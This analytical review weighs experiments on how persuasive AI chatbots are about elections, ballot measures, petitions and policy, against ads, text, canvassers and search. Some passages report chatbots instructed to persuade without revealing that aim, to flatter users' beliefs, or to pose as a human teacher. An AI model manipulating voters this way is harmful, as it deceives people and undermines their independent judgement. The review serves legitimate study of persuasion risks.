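None of these three experiments had a neutral control group. Each gap is the difference between people who talked to a chatbot supporting one candidate and people who talked to a chatbot supporting the rival. If both chatbots were equally persuasive, each moved people by about 5 points in Canada and Poland and by about 1.5 in the United States. So the 10-point gap in Canada probably reflects a smaller effect per chatbot than the 9.4 points that Hackenburg and colleagues measured against a control group.

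The American effect may be smaller because people already knew a lot about the candidates. A referee makes a similar point in the published peer reviews of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, the manuscript that became Lin and colleagues' paper, noting that presidential nominees are among the best-known figures in politics. The last column of the table fits this explanation. If much of a chatbot's effect comes from the facts it presents, the effect will be smaller on people who have already heard most of them.

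The chatbots also shifted how people said they would vote. In Canada, the share who said they would vote for Mark Carney's party was 8.4 percentage points higher among people who had talked to the pro-Carney chatbot than among those who had talked to the one for Pierre Poilievre. The equivalent difference for Harris was 3.1 points.

Lin and colleagues did use a control chatbot in their Massachusetts experiment on the psychedelics ballot measure, but only for people who already had strong views. Among 99 strong opponents, the chatbot in favour of the measure raised support by 14.8 points compared with the control, with an interval from 6.0 to 23.7. Among 209 strong supporters, the chatbot against it lowered support by 5.6 points. Among everyone in between, support differed by 22.7 points between people who talked to the chatbot in favour and people who talked to the one against. Like the Canadian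 figure, that difference combines the effects of both chatbots.

How long the effects last is less certain than summaries of the study suggest. Lin and colleagues contacted the US participants again more than a month later, and 84 percent responded. The usual summary, that about a third of the effect remained, is based on each person's change at follow-up, which averaged 34 percent of their change right after the conversation.

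But that method does not use the random assignment. Writing about their most important issue might shift people's answers whichever chatbot they talked to, and the method counts any lasting shift as lasting persuasion. Comparing people who had talked to opposing chatbots avoids this problem. In that comparison, the remaining gap was 0.75 points, about 26 percent of the original, and was not significantly different from zero.

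Lin and colleagues defend their method with simulations in which it detects a lasting effect about twice as often as the direct comparison does. But the simulations assume that the conversation causes all of the immediate change, which is in doubt. The US data are compatible with a third of the effect lasting, but also with none. The British follow-up is better evidence that some persuasion lasts a month, because the remaining effect was statistically significant.

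### Conversation against static text

A campaign can have a language model write a leaflet instead of building a chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore had some participants read a 200-word argument by the same model instead of talking to it, as a matched-source baseline. GPT-4o's text moved people by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the model moved them 2.9 points further. GPT-4.5's text moved people by 6.9 points, and a conversation added 3.6. The paper reports these advantages as 41 and 52 percent, although 2.9 is 48 percent of 6.1.

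Conversation was more persuasive, but the text had about two thirds of its effect and took perhaps a minute to read, compared with nine minutes of chat. For someone who would otherwise have read a text like this, a conversation adds about 3 points instead of 9 or 10.

Smaller experiments have not found even that advantage. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), Argyle, Busby and colleagues found that interactive messages on controversial US issues were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message. In another experiment, on immigration, Walter assigned Americans to a chatbot, to another participant who could earn a dollar by persuading them, or to a written list of arguments. All three were meant to move people closer to the middle of the scale, and their effects did not differ significantly.

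People in all three groups ended about 10 percentage points closer to the middle than they began. Some of that movement may have nothing to do with persuasion, and there was no untreated group to show how much. Walter excluded people who started in the middle, so anyone whose first answer was more extreme than usual was likely to give a more moderate one later. This shouldn't affect the comparison between groups, since it would happen in all of them.

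The simplest explanation for the conflict with Hackenburg and colleagues is Walter's small sample, with 287 people in the chatbot group and 277 in the text group. If ratings had a standard deviation of 25 points on a 100-point scale, the difference between the groups would have a margin of error of about 4 points. Adjusting for people's first answers would reduce this somewhat, but the trial could still easily miss a 3-point advantage, so its result is weak evidence that text and conversation are equally persuasive.

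The texts also differed. Walter gave the same list of arguments to the chatbot, the human persuaders and the readers. In the British experiments, the chatbot could bring up anything over nine minutes, while the text was only 200 words long. If chatbots persuade mainly by supplying information, their advantage should shrink when readers get the same information.

Information probably explains only part of the advantage, though. At 0.3 points per claim, an advantage of 3 points would require ten extra claims, and the average conversation in the British experiments contained only 5.6 claims. Some of the advantage may come from the chatbot answering a person's own objections, which a written message can't do.

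The goal of the persuasion could also matter. Someone who starts one step from the middle of Walter's scale can move only one step before reaching the target, which leaves a better persuader little room to outperform a weaker one. The effect of the topic is harder to assess. Most Americans have heard the main arguments about immigration, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues averaged over hundreds of issues, many of them less familiar. But the small sample and the shared arguments are probably enough to explain Walter's result even if the topic made no difference.

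Walter's participants enjoyed the chatbot more than the alternatives and felt that it addressed their concerns better. Even if a leaflet is equally persuasive to people who read it to the end, more people might stay with the chatbot.

### From opinions to signatures

A common complaint about these experiments is that moving a slider on a survey takes no effort. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots also change what people do. In September 2025 and March 2026, UK adults talked to leading models about real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, facial recognition and the welfare of pigs. The models were instructed to get people to sign without revealing that aim. The control group talked to a model about a neutral topic, such as recycling or artificial sweeteners. Everyone could then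 sign by entering their name and email address on a website.

The persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the second, they raised support for the petition by only 0.15 standard deviations. The effect on attitudes came mostly from people who did not yet support the petition, while the effect on signing came mostly from people who already did. A survey of opinions would not detect much of what the chatbot achieved, which was to get supporters to act, because their attitudes had little room to change.

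Instructing the chatbot to provide facts about the issue was the best way to change opinions, but in the second experiment it raised signing by 16.2 points, the least of the eight strategies tested. A combination of all the strategies raised signing by 23.7 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between a condition's effect on attitudes and its effect on signing, and they warn that studies of attitudes may be a poor guide to behaviour. The warning is sensible, but the evidence for it is weak. The correlation in the second experiment was 0.18, estimated from only eight strategies, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8.

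The petition experiments also had no group that received a written appeal. People in the control group could sign, but they hadn't just had several minutes of encouragement, and an email or a canvasser might have produced much of the same effect. The researchers reviewed earlier petition experiments and found that the chatbots' effects were comparable to those of other methods, including face-to-face canvassing, and in many cases larger. The earlier experiments varied a great deal, so they are a rough substitute for a direct comparison.

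### When people expect to be persuaded

Participants in these experiments had little reason to distrust the chatbot. Lin and colleagues told American participants that the AI was neutral and non-judgemental, and revealed its instructions only afterwards. People may become harder to persuade as they learn that chatbots can be instructed to promote a particular view.

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a short warning in a study of 3,208 Americans. Before talking to a persuasive chatbot, some participants read that language models can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. Their attitudes changed 48 percent less than those of people who saw no warning, with an interval from 37 to 60 percent. Also telling people which side the chatbot would argue for made no detectable further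 difference.

The warning may have reduced persuasion by even more than that. The chatbot argued against nearly everyone's initial view, so people whose first answer was unusually extreme would have drifted toward its side anyway. Because Orchinik and Rand had no group without a persuasive chatbot, their percentage counts this drift as part of the attitude change. A warning can't reduce that drift much, so it must have removed a larger share of the change the chatbot caused.

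Other evidence also suggests that suspicion makes chatbots less persuasive. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to talk people out of economic misconceptions and was less persuasive when people perceived it as politically biased. ChatGPT was arguing for the consensus among economists, so people who learn to distrust chatbots may reject good information along with the bad.

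Reading a warning a few minutes before a conversation differs from learning from experience. Orchinik and Rand also measured attitudes only once, right after the conversation. People might forget the warning within a week. They might also learn to trust an assistant that has been useful to them for years, in which case the effect could grow.

If people do become warier, the added effect of chatbots could fall by much more than half. In the earlier example with 10,000 voters, conversations moved people by 5 points and added 0.32 points across the population after displacement. If wariness cut the effect of a conversation by 48 percent, to 2.6 points, while the displaced sources still moved people by 1.8 points, the chatbot would add 0.10 × (2.6 − 1.8), or 0.08 points, a quarter as much as before.

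### Who takes part and what they would have read

These experiments assign people at random, so they give good evidence of how a conversation affects participants, but it's harder to say how it would affect anyone else. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants were not representative of the UK, though weighting them by age, sex and education barely changed the results. Weighting can't correct for differences the survey didn't measure, such as how willing people are to argue with a machine. A referee of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* noted that people who choose to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be more open to new arguments, and that distraction and cynicism could weaken the effect in a real campaign.

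The bias could also go the other way. Someone who brings up a ballot measure with her own assistant may be undecided and looking for a reason to choose, which would make her easier to persuade than a paid participant assigned the topic at random. These experiments don't show which kind of person is more common.

The Canadian experiment also left out rival messages, since each person heard from a chatbot on only one side. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, point out that voters in a real campaign hear many competing messages and can ignore any of them. If both parties ran equally persuasive chatbots and reached the same voters, their effects would largely cancel out.

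A placebo also doesn't represent what people would otherwise have read. Another referee suggested that the findings might be "mildly reassuring", since cable news, social media posts and the theories of friends and relatives also have flaws. Testing this would require comparing chatbots with those sources. The same language models wrote the 200-word texts in the British experiments, so the experiments measured what conversation adds to AI writing, but not what AI adds to the ads and articles that voters already see.

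## Chatbots against campaign advertising

A campaign that builds a chatbot could have spent the money on ads, so ads are a natural matched-source baseline. They also have a much longer record in real elections than chatbots. A single ad can move opinion by 10 points or more in surveys, but researchers have often struggled to detect any effect in the field.

### Ads in real campaigns

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 field experiments on how campaign contact and advertising affect Americans' choice of candidate, and found an average effect of zero. It added nine new experiments, conducted by the advocacy group Working America, which increased the statistical evidence on personal contact tenfold and also showed an average effect of zero.

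"The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections" found that campaigns persuaded voters only in two unusual situations. The first was when a candidate took very unpopular positions and the campaign put exceptional effort into finding persuadable voters. The second was when campaigns contacted people long before election day and measured the effect immediately, but that effect faded.

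This evidence is stronger for canvassing than for ads, because the nine new experiments tested only personal contact. It also concerns candidates in general elections, where many people vote for their party. Campaigns may have more effect on ballot measures. Kalla and Broockman cite a 2015 experiment by Todd Rogers and Joel Middleton, who randomized precincts and found that independent groups' campaigns influenced the results of ballot initiatives.

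For the six weeks before the 2020 presidential election, Meta and its academic partners removed political ads from the feeds of a random subset of 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. According to *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, removing the ads had no detectable effect on political knowledge, polarization, views of the candidates, turnout, campaign contributions or the perceived legitimacy of the election. Separate results for Democrats and Republicans were also null.

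The treatment removed both parties' ads, so their effects could have cancelled out, but that probably doesn't fully explain the result. Most presidential ads went to a party's own supporters, so a Democrat in the treatment group mainly lost Democratic ads, and still nothing detectable changed. Many of the ads weren't meant to change anyone's mind, since the most common kind asked for money. An ad written to win over undecided voters might have a larger effect than the average ad in this experiment. Participants could also still see political ads on television and other websites.

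According to a Cato Institute brief on the study, an extra $1,000 of a party's spending on Facebook and Instagram ads yielded at most 30 net votes, counting both new voters and people who switched, so each vote cost at least $33. The brief also cites earlier research in which television ads yielded about 6 votes per $1,000, or about $167 a vote. Because showing someone an ad costs so little, ads can be worth buying even when their effect is too small to detect among tens of thousands of people.

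### Ads and chatbots in the same trial

Chen and colleagues compared chatbots with human persuasion in two survey experiments with a total of 10,417 Americans. In December 2024, they tested a chatbot running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet against a three-minute video in which a teacher described undocumented students who did well at school but couldn't afford college. Five weeks later, support for the students was 0.206 points higher in the chatbot group than in the placebo group on a five-point scale, and 0.196 points higher in the video group. The difference between the chatbot and the video was far too small to distinguish from zero.

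Three minutes is long for a campaign message, so in March 2025 the researchers used real ads of 30 to 60 seconds. They also used a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In August 2025, Chen, Kalla and Le repeated part of the comparison with models from four companies (*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*). The table shows how much each treatment raised the share of people on its side immediately afterwards, in percentage points above the placebo.

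| Position argued for | Ad, March 2025 | Chatbot, March 2025 | Ad, August 2025 | Chatbots, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-state tuition for undocumented immigrants | 19.1 | 20.3 | 13.5 | 20.3 |
| No $15 minimum wage | 9.7 | 12.5 | 5.9 (estimated) | 13.6 |
| Transgender people's choice of restroom | 9.8 | 6.0 | not tested | not tested |

In March, ads and chatbots were about equally persuasive. Across the three issues, the share of people persuaded differed by 0.1 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 2 points. On the five-point scale, the ads were slightly ahead, by 0.059 points. The ad on restrooms was clearly more persuasive than the chatbot. Each trial compares chatbots with one ad per issue, not with ads in general.

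In August, the chatbots clearly beat the ad on immigration, by 20.3 points to 13.5. All four models did better than the ad, ranging from 18.8 points for Grok 4 to 22.4 for Claude Sonnet 4. Chen, Kalla and Le conclude that newer models have overtaken campaign ads, and that recent gains in general capability have made models substantially more persuasive.

The table doesn't support the second conclusion. The chatbots' effect on immigration was the same in both trials, and on the minimum wage it rose by only about a point. The chatbots moved ahead of the ad on immigration because the ad's effect was 5.6 points smaller than in March. A different ad, different participants or chance could each have contributed to that drop. Since the August trial assigned people at random, it is good evidence that these chatbots were more persuasive than that ad, but not that they were more persuasive than the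 March chatbot.

The instructions also changed between the trials. In March, Chen and colleagues told their chatbots to write at an eighth-grade reading level and keep each reply under 60 words, and the median chatbot wrote 281 words in total. In August, half of the chatbots were told only to persuade and the other half to rely on information, and the median rose to 614 words. It is a little surprising that writing twice as much did not produce a larger effect.

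Instructions to use facts also did not reliably make the models more persuasive, although they had worked best in the British experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. These instructions lowered GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 points. In November 2025, Chen, Kalla and Le tested newer models on another 6,157 people. The same instructions lowered GPT-5's effect from 20.4 to 11.0 points but slightly raised that of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Because the results differ by model, a campaign would have to test its own combination of model and instructions.

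The November experiment had no ad condition, because the researchers thought the August results had settled the question. So the claim that GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 is more persuasive than an ad relies on comparing separate experiments. The immigration ad's results show how much an effect can vary between experiments.

All these comparisons are per person, not per minute of attention. The immigration ad in March lasted 43 seconds, while participants could spend up to 500 seconds with the chatbot. The extra time doesn't disadvantage the campaign in a survey, but outside one, people are much more likely to sit through the ad than a long chatbot conversation.

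### The missing minimum wage ad

The August trial was meant to include an ad against a $15 minimum wage, but a technical fault showed those participants a blank page. Chen, Kalla and Le moved them into the placebo group. This has little effect on the chatbot estimate, because a blank page doesn't persuade anyone, but the fault left the trial with no ad to compare with the chatbots.

The researchers used the March 2025 result instead. The ad moved people by 9.7 points in March, but the participants differed somewhat from those in August. To adjust for this, the researchers gave more weight to March participants who resembled the August ones on ten characteristics measured before the treatment. For example, if an ad moves Democrats by 4 points and Republicans by 16, its average effect is 10 points in a sample split evenly between the parties. Reweighting that sample to match one that is three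 quarters Democratic gives an average effect of 7 points.

Reweighting lowered the estimate for the minimum wage ad from 9.7 to 5.9 points, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots. That is a large adjustment for samples whose differences the researchers describe as small. The standard error halved, from 1.6 to 0.8 points, although reweighting usually makes an estimate less precise. Reweighting also cannot correct for something neither survey measured, such as a change in the news about wages between March and August.

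Without the adjustment, the chatbots still lead by 3.9 points, with a margin of error of about 3.4. They were probably more persuasive than the ad on this issue too. But nobody in the same trial saw the ad, so this evidence is much weaker than the result on immigration, and the adjusted gap of nearly 8 points is doubtful.

### What a persuaded voter costs

Chen and colleagues also estimated that persuading one voter costs $100 with ads and $48 to $74 with chatbots. Hedrih (2026) reported nearly the same figures in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* when the study appeared in the Journal of Experimental Political Science. Chatbots look cheaper only because Chen and colleagues reduced the survey effect for ads but not for chatbots.

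The calculation for ads has four steps:

1. In the survey experiment, the video still raised support by about 5 percentage points five weeks later.
2. People pay less attention to ads in ordinary life, so the researchers multiplied this by a deflator of 1 percent. That leaves 0.05 points, or one persuaded voter per 2,000 views.
3. Campaign practitioners put the cost of YouTube ads that viewers cannot skip at $50 per 1,000 views, or 5 cents each.
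4. Two thousand views at 5 cents cost $100.

The calculation for chatbots starts with the cost of getting someone to talk:

1. The researchers spent $199.74 on Meta ads inviting people to chat, which produced 55 conversations in which the person wrote something. Each cost $3.63.
2. Running the model cost another 5 cents, for a total of $3.68.
3. The researchers assumed that each conversation had the full 5-point effect from the survey, or one persuaded voter per 20 conversations.
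4. Twenty conversations at $3.68 cost $74.

Offering people a dollar to chat lowered the cost to $2.64 per conversation, or $53 per persuaded voter. Recruiting people through Prolific cost $2.39 per conversation, or $48 per persuaded voter.

The deflator of 1 percent came from a survey of 12 academics and campaign practitioners. Chen and colleagues told them that a video had moved opinion by 16 points and asked how much of that effect would remain in a real campaign. The median answer was 14 percent, with a range of 1 to 60 percent. The researchers used the lowest answer, partly because field experiments usually find effects that small and partly because experts tend to overestimate persuasion.

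They call this choice conservative. It gives a cautious estimate of what ads can do, but it also makes chatbots look cheaper by comparison. They acknowledge that they may overstate the chatbot effect by not adjusting it downward.

The last two columns of the next table are a new calculation that Chen and colleagues did not publish. It uses the original costs and the 5-point effect and changes only the deflators.

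| Method | Cost per view or conversation | Published: ads 1%, chatbots 100% | Ads 14%, chatbots 100% | Both 14% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube ad | $0.05 | $100 | $7 | $7 |
| Chatbot, unpaid Meta ad | $3.68 | $74 | $74 | $526 |
| Chatbot, paid Meta ad | $2.64 | $53 | $53 | $377 |
| Chatbot, Prolific | $2.39 | $48 | $48 | $341 |

With the experts' median deflator, ads cost about $7 per persuaded voter, less than any chatbot option even if conversations keep their full survey effect. If conversations lose as much of their effect as ads do, a chatbot recruited through unpaid Meta ads costs about $526 per persuaded voter. Whenever the two deflators are equal, that chatbot costs about 74 times as much per persuaded voter as an ad, because a conversation costs 74 times as much as an ad view and is assumed to have the same effect.

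Using the same deflator for chatbots and ads probably underestimates chatbots' persuasive effect. A deflator partly corrects for people ignoring ads that they would have had to watch in a survey. Someone who answers a chatbot is paying some attention, and the $3.68 already includes the cost of finding that person. Many of these people may still write one short message and leave, so the right deflator for chatbots is presumably between 14 and 100 percent. With a deflator of 50 percent, the unpaid Meta route would cost $147.

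The published ranking also depends on the price of ads. In Google's data, ads cost $2.70 to $8.10 per 1,000 views. At those prices, ads cost only $5 to $16 per persuaded voter even with the 1 percent deflator, so chatbots are cheaper only if ads have both the lowest deflator and the highest price.

But the field evidence suggests that $7 is too low for ads. If a view costs 5 cents and the survey effect is 5 points, the cost per persuaded voter is $1 divided by the deflator. The $167 per vote for television ads would then imply a deflator of 0.6 percent, and the $33 minimum for Facebook and Instagram ads a deflator of at most 3 percent. Both are much closer to the researchers' 1 percent than to the experts' 14 percent.

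This check is rough because the field figures are about presidential votes and the survey asked about college tuition. Both chatbots and ads have a harder time changing people's opinions of presidential candidates. In the US election experiment by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, each chatbot moved candidate preference by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. If we treat that as 1.5 extra votes per 100 conversations, a vote would cost $245 through unpaid Meta ads, before adjusting for fading or deflation. So the low deflator for ads seems reasonable, at least for presidential elections, but it doesn't seem reasonable to leave the chatbot effect at 100 percent.

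Some smaller problems affect both methods. The experts estimated the effect of an ad one day after viewing, but Chen and colleagues applied the deflator to the effect after five weeks. This counts the first day's fading twice and makes ads look slightly too expensive. The 5-point effect may be too low, because the appendix reports about 7 points for the tuition question after five weeks. Using 7 points would lower all the costs by more than a quarter without changing their order. The calculation also assumes one view per person, but real campaigns repeat their ads. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) studied a programme that cost $8.9 million and ran for eight months.

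### Getting people to talk

Cost per persuaded voter matters less if few people will talk to the chatbot. The unpaid Meta ad reached 14,523 accounts and got 650 clicks, but only 55 people, or 0.4 percent of those reached, wrote to the chatbot. When Chen and colleagues offered a dollar, 73 of the 8,253 people reached (0.9 percent) had the longer conversations mentioned earlier, and another 29 wrote only one message. In 59 percent of the paid chats, the person wrote nothing and saw only the chatbot's greeting, which contained no argument.

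From the 73 longer conversations, Chen and colleagues estimate that showing 130 million American adults a paid ad inviting them to chat would produce 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. A month of YouTube ads would reach about 42 million people and yield 21,000 votes. Under their assumptions, the two methods work about equally well per person reached, although they say that ads are easier to scale. The YouTube ads would change the votes of 0.05 percent of viewers, and the invitation to chat would change the votes of 0.044 percent. If the chatbot's effect shrinks to 14 percent of its size in the survey, the invitation would yield about 8,000 votes.

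This estimate extrapolates from 73 conversations, and the researchers suspect it is an upper bound because people respond more readily to a university than to other organisations. Recruiting paid survey participants wouldn't solve the problem, because Prolific has only about 110,000 active users in the United States, and talking to all of them would yield about 5,500 votes.

People seem more willing to chat when a survey asks about it hypothetically. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to name an issue they cared about. Participants then read about a campaign that disagreed with them and wanted to talk, through either a human or an AI chatbot. On a seven-point scale, their average interest was close to the midpoint, at 3.58 in the United States and 3.80 in Britain. Whether the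 campaign used a human or an AI made no detectable difference.

The response to the Meta ads suggests that stated interest poorly predicts what people will do when an invitation interrupts their scrolling. The Spokesman-Review quotes Ethan Porter, who studies disinformation at George Washington University, as expecting that outside experiments it will be "very hard to persuade people even to engage with these chatbots".

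But the survey did find other drawbacks to using AI. On seven-point scales, people rated AI outreach 0.58 points less acceptable than human outreach in the United States and 0.55 points less in Britain. They also rated the organisation behind it about half a point lower and were more inclined to avoid future contact from campaigns. A campaign that persuades a few people with a chatbot could therefore lose goodwill among others who only hear about it, and the cost per persuaded voter does not include that loss.

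### AI text messages in the 2026 midterms

In the 2026 midterms, campaigns could text voters directly, so they did not have to draw people to a chatbot. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, a growing number of campaigns used language models to hold text conversations with voters, mostly to learn what they cared about but sometimes to change their minds. One was the campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democratic House candidate in West Virginia, although he described himself as "personally pretty against AI".

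A Republican strategist quoted in NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) said that a person almost always writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over when the voter replies. The firm Vector Political told NPR that it had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. It said that 5 to 10 percent of people replied, and that 10 to 20 percent of those who replied exchanged ten or more texts. That would mean 0.5 to 2 percent of recipients had a conversation of that length.

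The response rate was similar in a Wisconsin Supreme Court race that April. A group called Defend Our Courts texted more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided, offering a virtual assistant to answer questions about the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. Just over 10,000 replied, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). That is about 0.9 percent, the same share as had a longer conversation after seeing the paid Meta ad, although a reply could be just a request to stop texting.

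If all 10,000 people had a real conversation with the chatbot, and those conversations had the lasting 5-point effect from the tuition survey, the chatbot would have gained Taylor about 500 votes. With a deflator of 14 percent, it would have gained 70. Taylor won easily, but that isn't evidence that the texts worked.

Recruiting people for chatbot conversations by text may not be much cheaper than recruiting them through Meta ads. Assuming a text costs 3 cents, and at Wisconsin's response rate of one reply per 110 texts, a conversation costs about $3.30 plus the cost of running the model, close to the $3.68 on Meta. The main advantage of texting is that a campaign can contact nearly anyone whose number it has, choose undecided voters, and text them again the next week.

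But the campaigns would have sent texts anyway, so placebo trials overstate what the AI adds for many of these voters. Josh Justice, who runs the texting platform Peerly, told NPR that he expected every House and Senate campaign to send them in 2026. Such texts seem to have little effect, at least on turnout. Northeastern University's *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds* (2026) reports only a slight increase. Where a volunteer would have answered the voter's questions, the chatbot adds only the difference between its persuasiveness and the volunteer's.

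In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people in the UK discuss policy issues by text with an AI or another person. Randomly chosen members of the public moved opinion 4.7 points more than a neutral chat did, elite competitive debaters 8.3 points more, and the AI 12.9 points more. In a separate experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for the charity Save the Children.

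Much of the AI's advantage came from writing more and faster. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had trained against it.

Campaign texts are usually short. Convos, the company behind the Wisconsin assistant, advises its clients to open with a sentence, an introduction and a question. A chatbot that writes such short messages might lose much of its advantage over an elite debater, but campaign volunteers are probably closer to the randomly chosen members of the public. The chatbot would also keep the advantage of scale, since it can answer thousands of voters at once and no campaign has that many volunteers available to reply.

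California and North Dakota now require campaigns to tell people in the first message if they are talking to a virtual assistant, NPR reported. This disclosure probably won't make the chatbots much less persuasive. In a December 2024 experiment by Chen and colleagues, a chatbot that identified itself as an AI was as persuasive as one that posed as Nicole, a teacher from El Paso. The warning in Orchinik and Rand's study roughly halved persuasion, but it went further than disclosing that the chatbot was an AI.

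## Chatbots against search engines and reference texts

A campaign's text message mostly reaches people who weren't looking for information, so an ad or a leaflet is a reasonable comparison. But our California voter, who asks a chatbot what a proposition would cost, has already decided to look something up. Without the chatbot, she would probably have typed much the same question into Google. In the displacement formula, d is therefore close to 1 for people like her, and the chatbot adds roughly T − S, its own effect minus that of the search.

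It isn't clear whether a search engine or a chatbot would mislead users more. The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* points out that a search engine returns a list of varied sources, while a chatbot gives a single fluent answer. A list lets users see that sources disagree, but they may click only on the ones that suit them, or trust a bad one. Chatbot users depend on one summary, which may contain errors or a slant but may also cover arguments they would have skipped.

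### The trials at the UK AI Security Institute

The institute is a government body that tests AI systems. Its researchers, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, ran randomized trials with 2,858 people in the UK. Only 1,147 of them took part in the comparison between chatbots and search, which had four steps:

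1. Participants rated their agreement with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19, on a seven-point scale. The true statements came from reports by think tanks with varied political leanings.
2. The researchers randomly assigned each person either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) or a search engine.
3. Each person used that tool to research two of the four topics, chosen at random.
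4. Participants rated all the statements again.

In this design, the topics a person didn't research are a no-treatment baseline, and the search group is a matched-source baseline. The table shows the results with 95 percent credible intervals, ranges that contain the true value with 95 percent probability if the statistical model is right.

| Outcome | Effect of researching a topic | Chatbot effect minus search effect |
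|---|---|---|
| Belief in true statements relative to false ones | 0.26 (0.19 to 0.32) | 0.02 (−0.09 to 0.13) |
| Agreement with progressive views relative to conservative ones | 0.23 (0.13 to 0.33) | 0.02 (−0.12 to 0.16) |
| Distrust of institutions, experts, media and technology relative to trust | −0.08 (−0.17 to 0.01) | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) |

The numbers are in log-odds, the statistical model's units, not points on the seven-point scale, so they are most useful for comparison with each other. Doing research improved people's knowledge by 0.26, and the gain was 0.02 larger with a chatbot than with search. Chatbot users also finished sooner, after about 18 minutes instead of 20.

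The interval for the difference in knowledge allows for chatbots having taught people up to about a third of the average gain less than search, or up to half of it more. This rules out the worst fear about chatbots' factual errors, that people would learn nothing from them or end up worse informed. But it doesn't show that the two sources are equally good. Luettgau and colleagues decided in advance that a difference within 0.05 of zero would be negligible, and they treat their interval as support for equality because it contains this whole range. An equivalence test requires the whole interval to fall inside the range, and theirs is more than twice as wide as the range. Even if the true difference were exactly zero, they would need about five times as many participants to pass.

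The evidence on political views is weaker still. Doing research moved people toward progressive views whether they used a chatbot or searched the web. The interval for the difference between the two groups includes values more than half as large as the shift itself, in both directions, so the data are compatible with a chatbot moving people considerably further than search does.

Some of the statements were also poor tests of knowledge. The statement that renewables provide half of UK energy was marked true, but they provide about half of the UK's electricity and much less of its energy overall. The statement that some scientists had claimed lockdowns had little effect on death rates was marked false, although some scientists had claimed this. Anyone who checked these statements carefully, with either tool, would have scored worse. Such errors probably reduce the measured gain and make it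 harder to detect a difference between the tools.

The remaining 1,711 participants used GPT-4o. Some talked to the ordinary version, and others to one instructed to flatter their existing beliefs or to persuade them of a randomly chosen set of opinions. The instructions did not detectably change how well people distinguished true statements from false ones (0.03, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.12). Luettgau and colleagues conclude that the instructed chatbots did not change people's views any more than the ordinary one.

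That conclusion is too strong. The persuasive chatbot was allowed to use only accurate information, so there was little reason to expect it to make people worse at recognising facts. It also argued for each side about half the time, so any shifts to the left and right would cancel out in the average. To detect persuasion, researchers have to score each person's movement toward the side their chatbot argued for, as Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues did in their British experiments. The trial also had no search group, so it can't show whether a persuasive chatbot changes minds more than a search does.

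### Google, the voter guide and one-sided questions

In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey randomly assigned people to use ChatGPT, Google or no outside help in two nationally representative US experiments, one on crime rates and one on vaccine safety. ChatGPT users learned more than people with no help, but not substantively more than Google users, so the chatbot's measured effect depended on the comparison group. ChatGPT users did show a better understanding than Google users of the material they had researched, so the tools may not be equal on every measure of learning.

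A chatbot and a search engine usually differ in content as well as format. In Ash and colleagues' BallotBot trial, both groups relied on the official voter guide, so the content was the same. BallotBot's users did better on harder questions and answered each about 7 seconds faster. On basic questions, whose answers were near the start of the guide, they did no better and took about 5 seconds longer. A week later, both groups took a quiz without their source, and their average scores did not differ. The chatbot apparently helped people find answers in a long document but not remember them. Luettgau and colleagues tested people only right after they had used a chatbot or search engine, so their trial doesn't show whether what people learn from each lasts equally long.

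Ash and colleagues also report that BallotBot reduced overconfidence. Confident wrong answers to the harder questions fell by 13.6 percentage points, but wrong answers overall fell by 13.7, so the first drop may only reflect people giving fewer wrong answers.

BallotBot also made people more curious. At the end of the survey, about 11.6 percent of the chatbot group clicked through to read about another proposition, compared with 6.8 percent of the guide group. If a chatbot leads our voter to look up propositions she would otherwise have ignored, some of her conversations replace nothing, and d is lower than it first appears.

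People may also ask a chatbot different questions than they would ask a search engine. *Generative Echo Chamber* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024) reports an early experiment in which 115 Americans researched universal health care, sanctuary cities or student debt. Some used a search engine and others a chatbot built on GPT-4, but both tools drew on the same 47 documents, chosen to balance the two sides. A measure of how far people's queries favoured their existing view averaged 1.5 percent with the search engine and 15 to 16 percent with the chatbot, whether or not it showed references. In a second experiment, a chatbot biased toward the user's view made queries even more one-sided.

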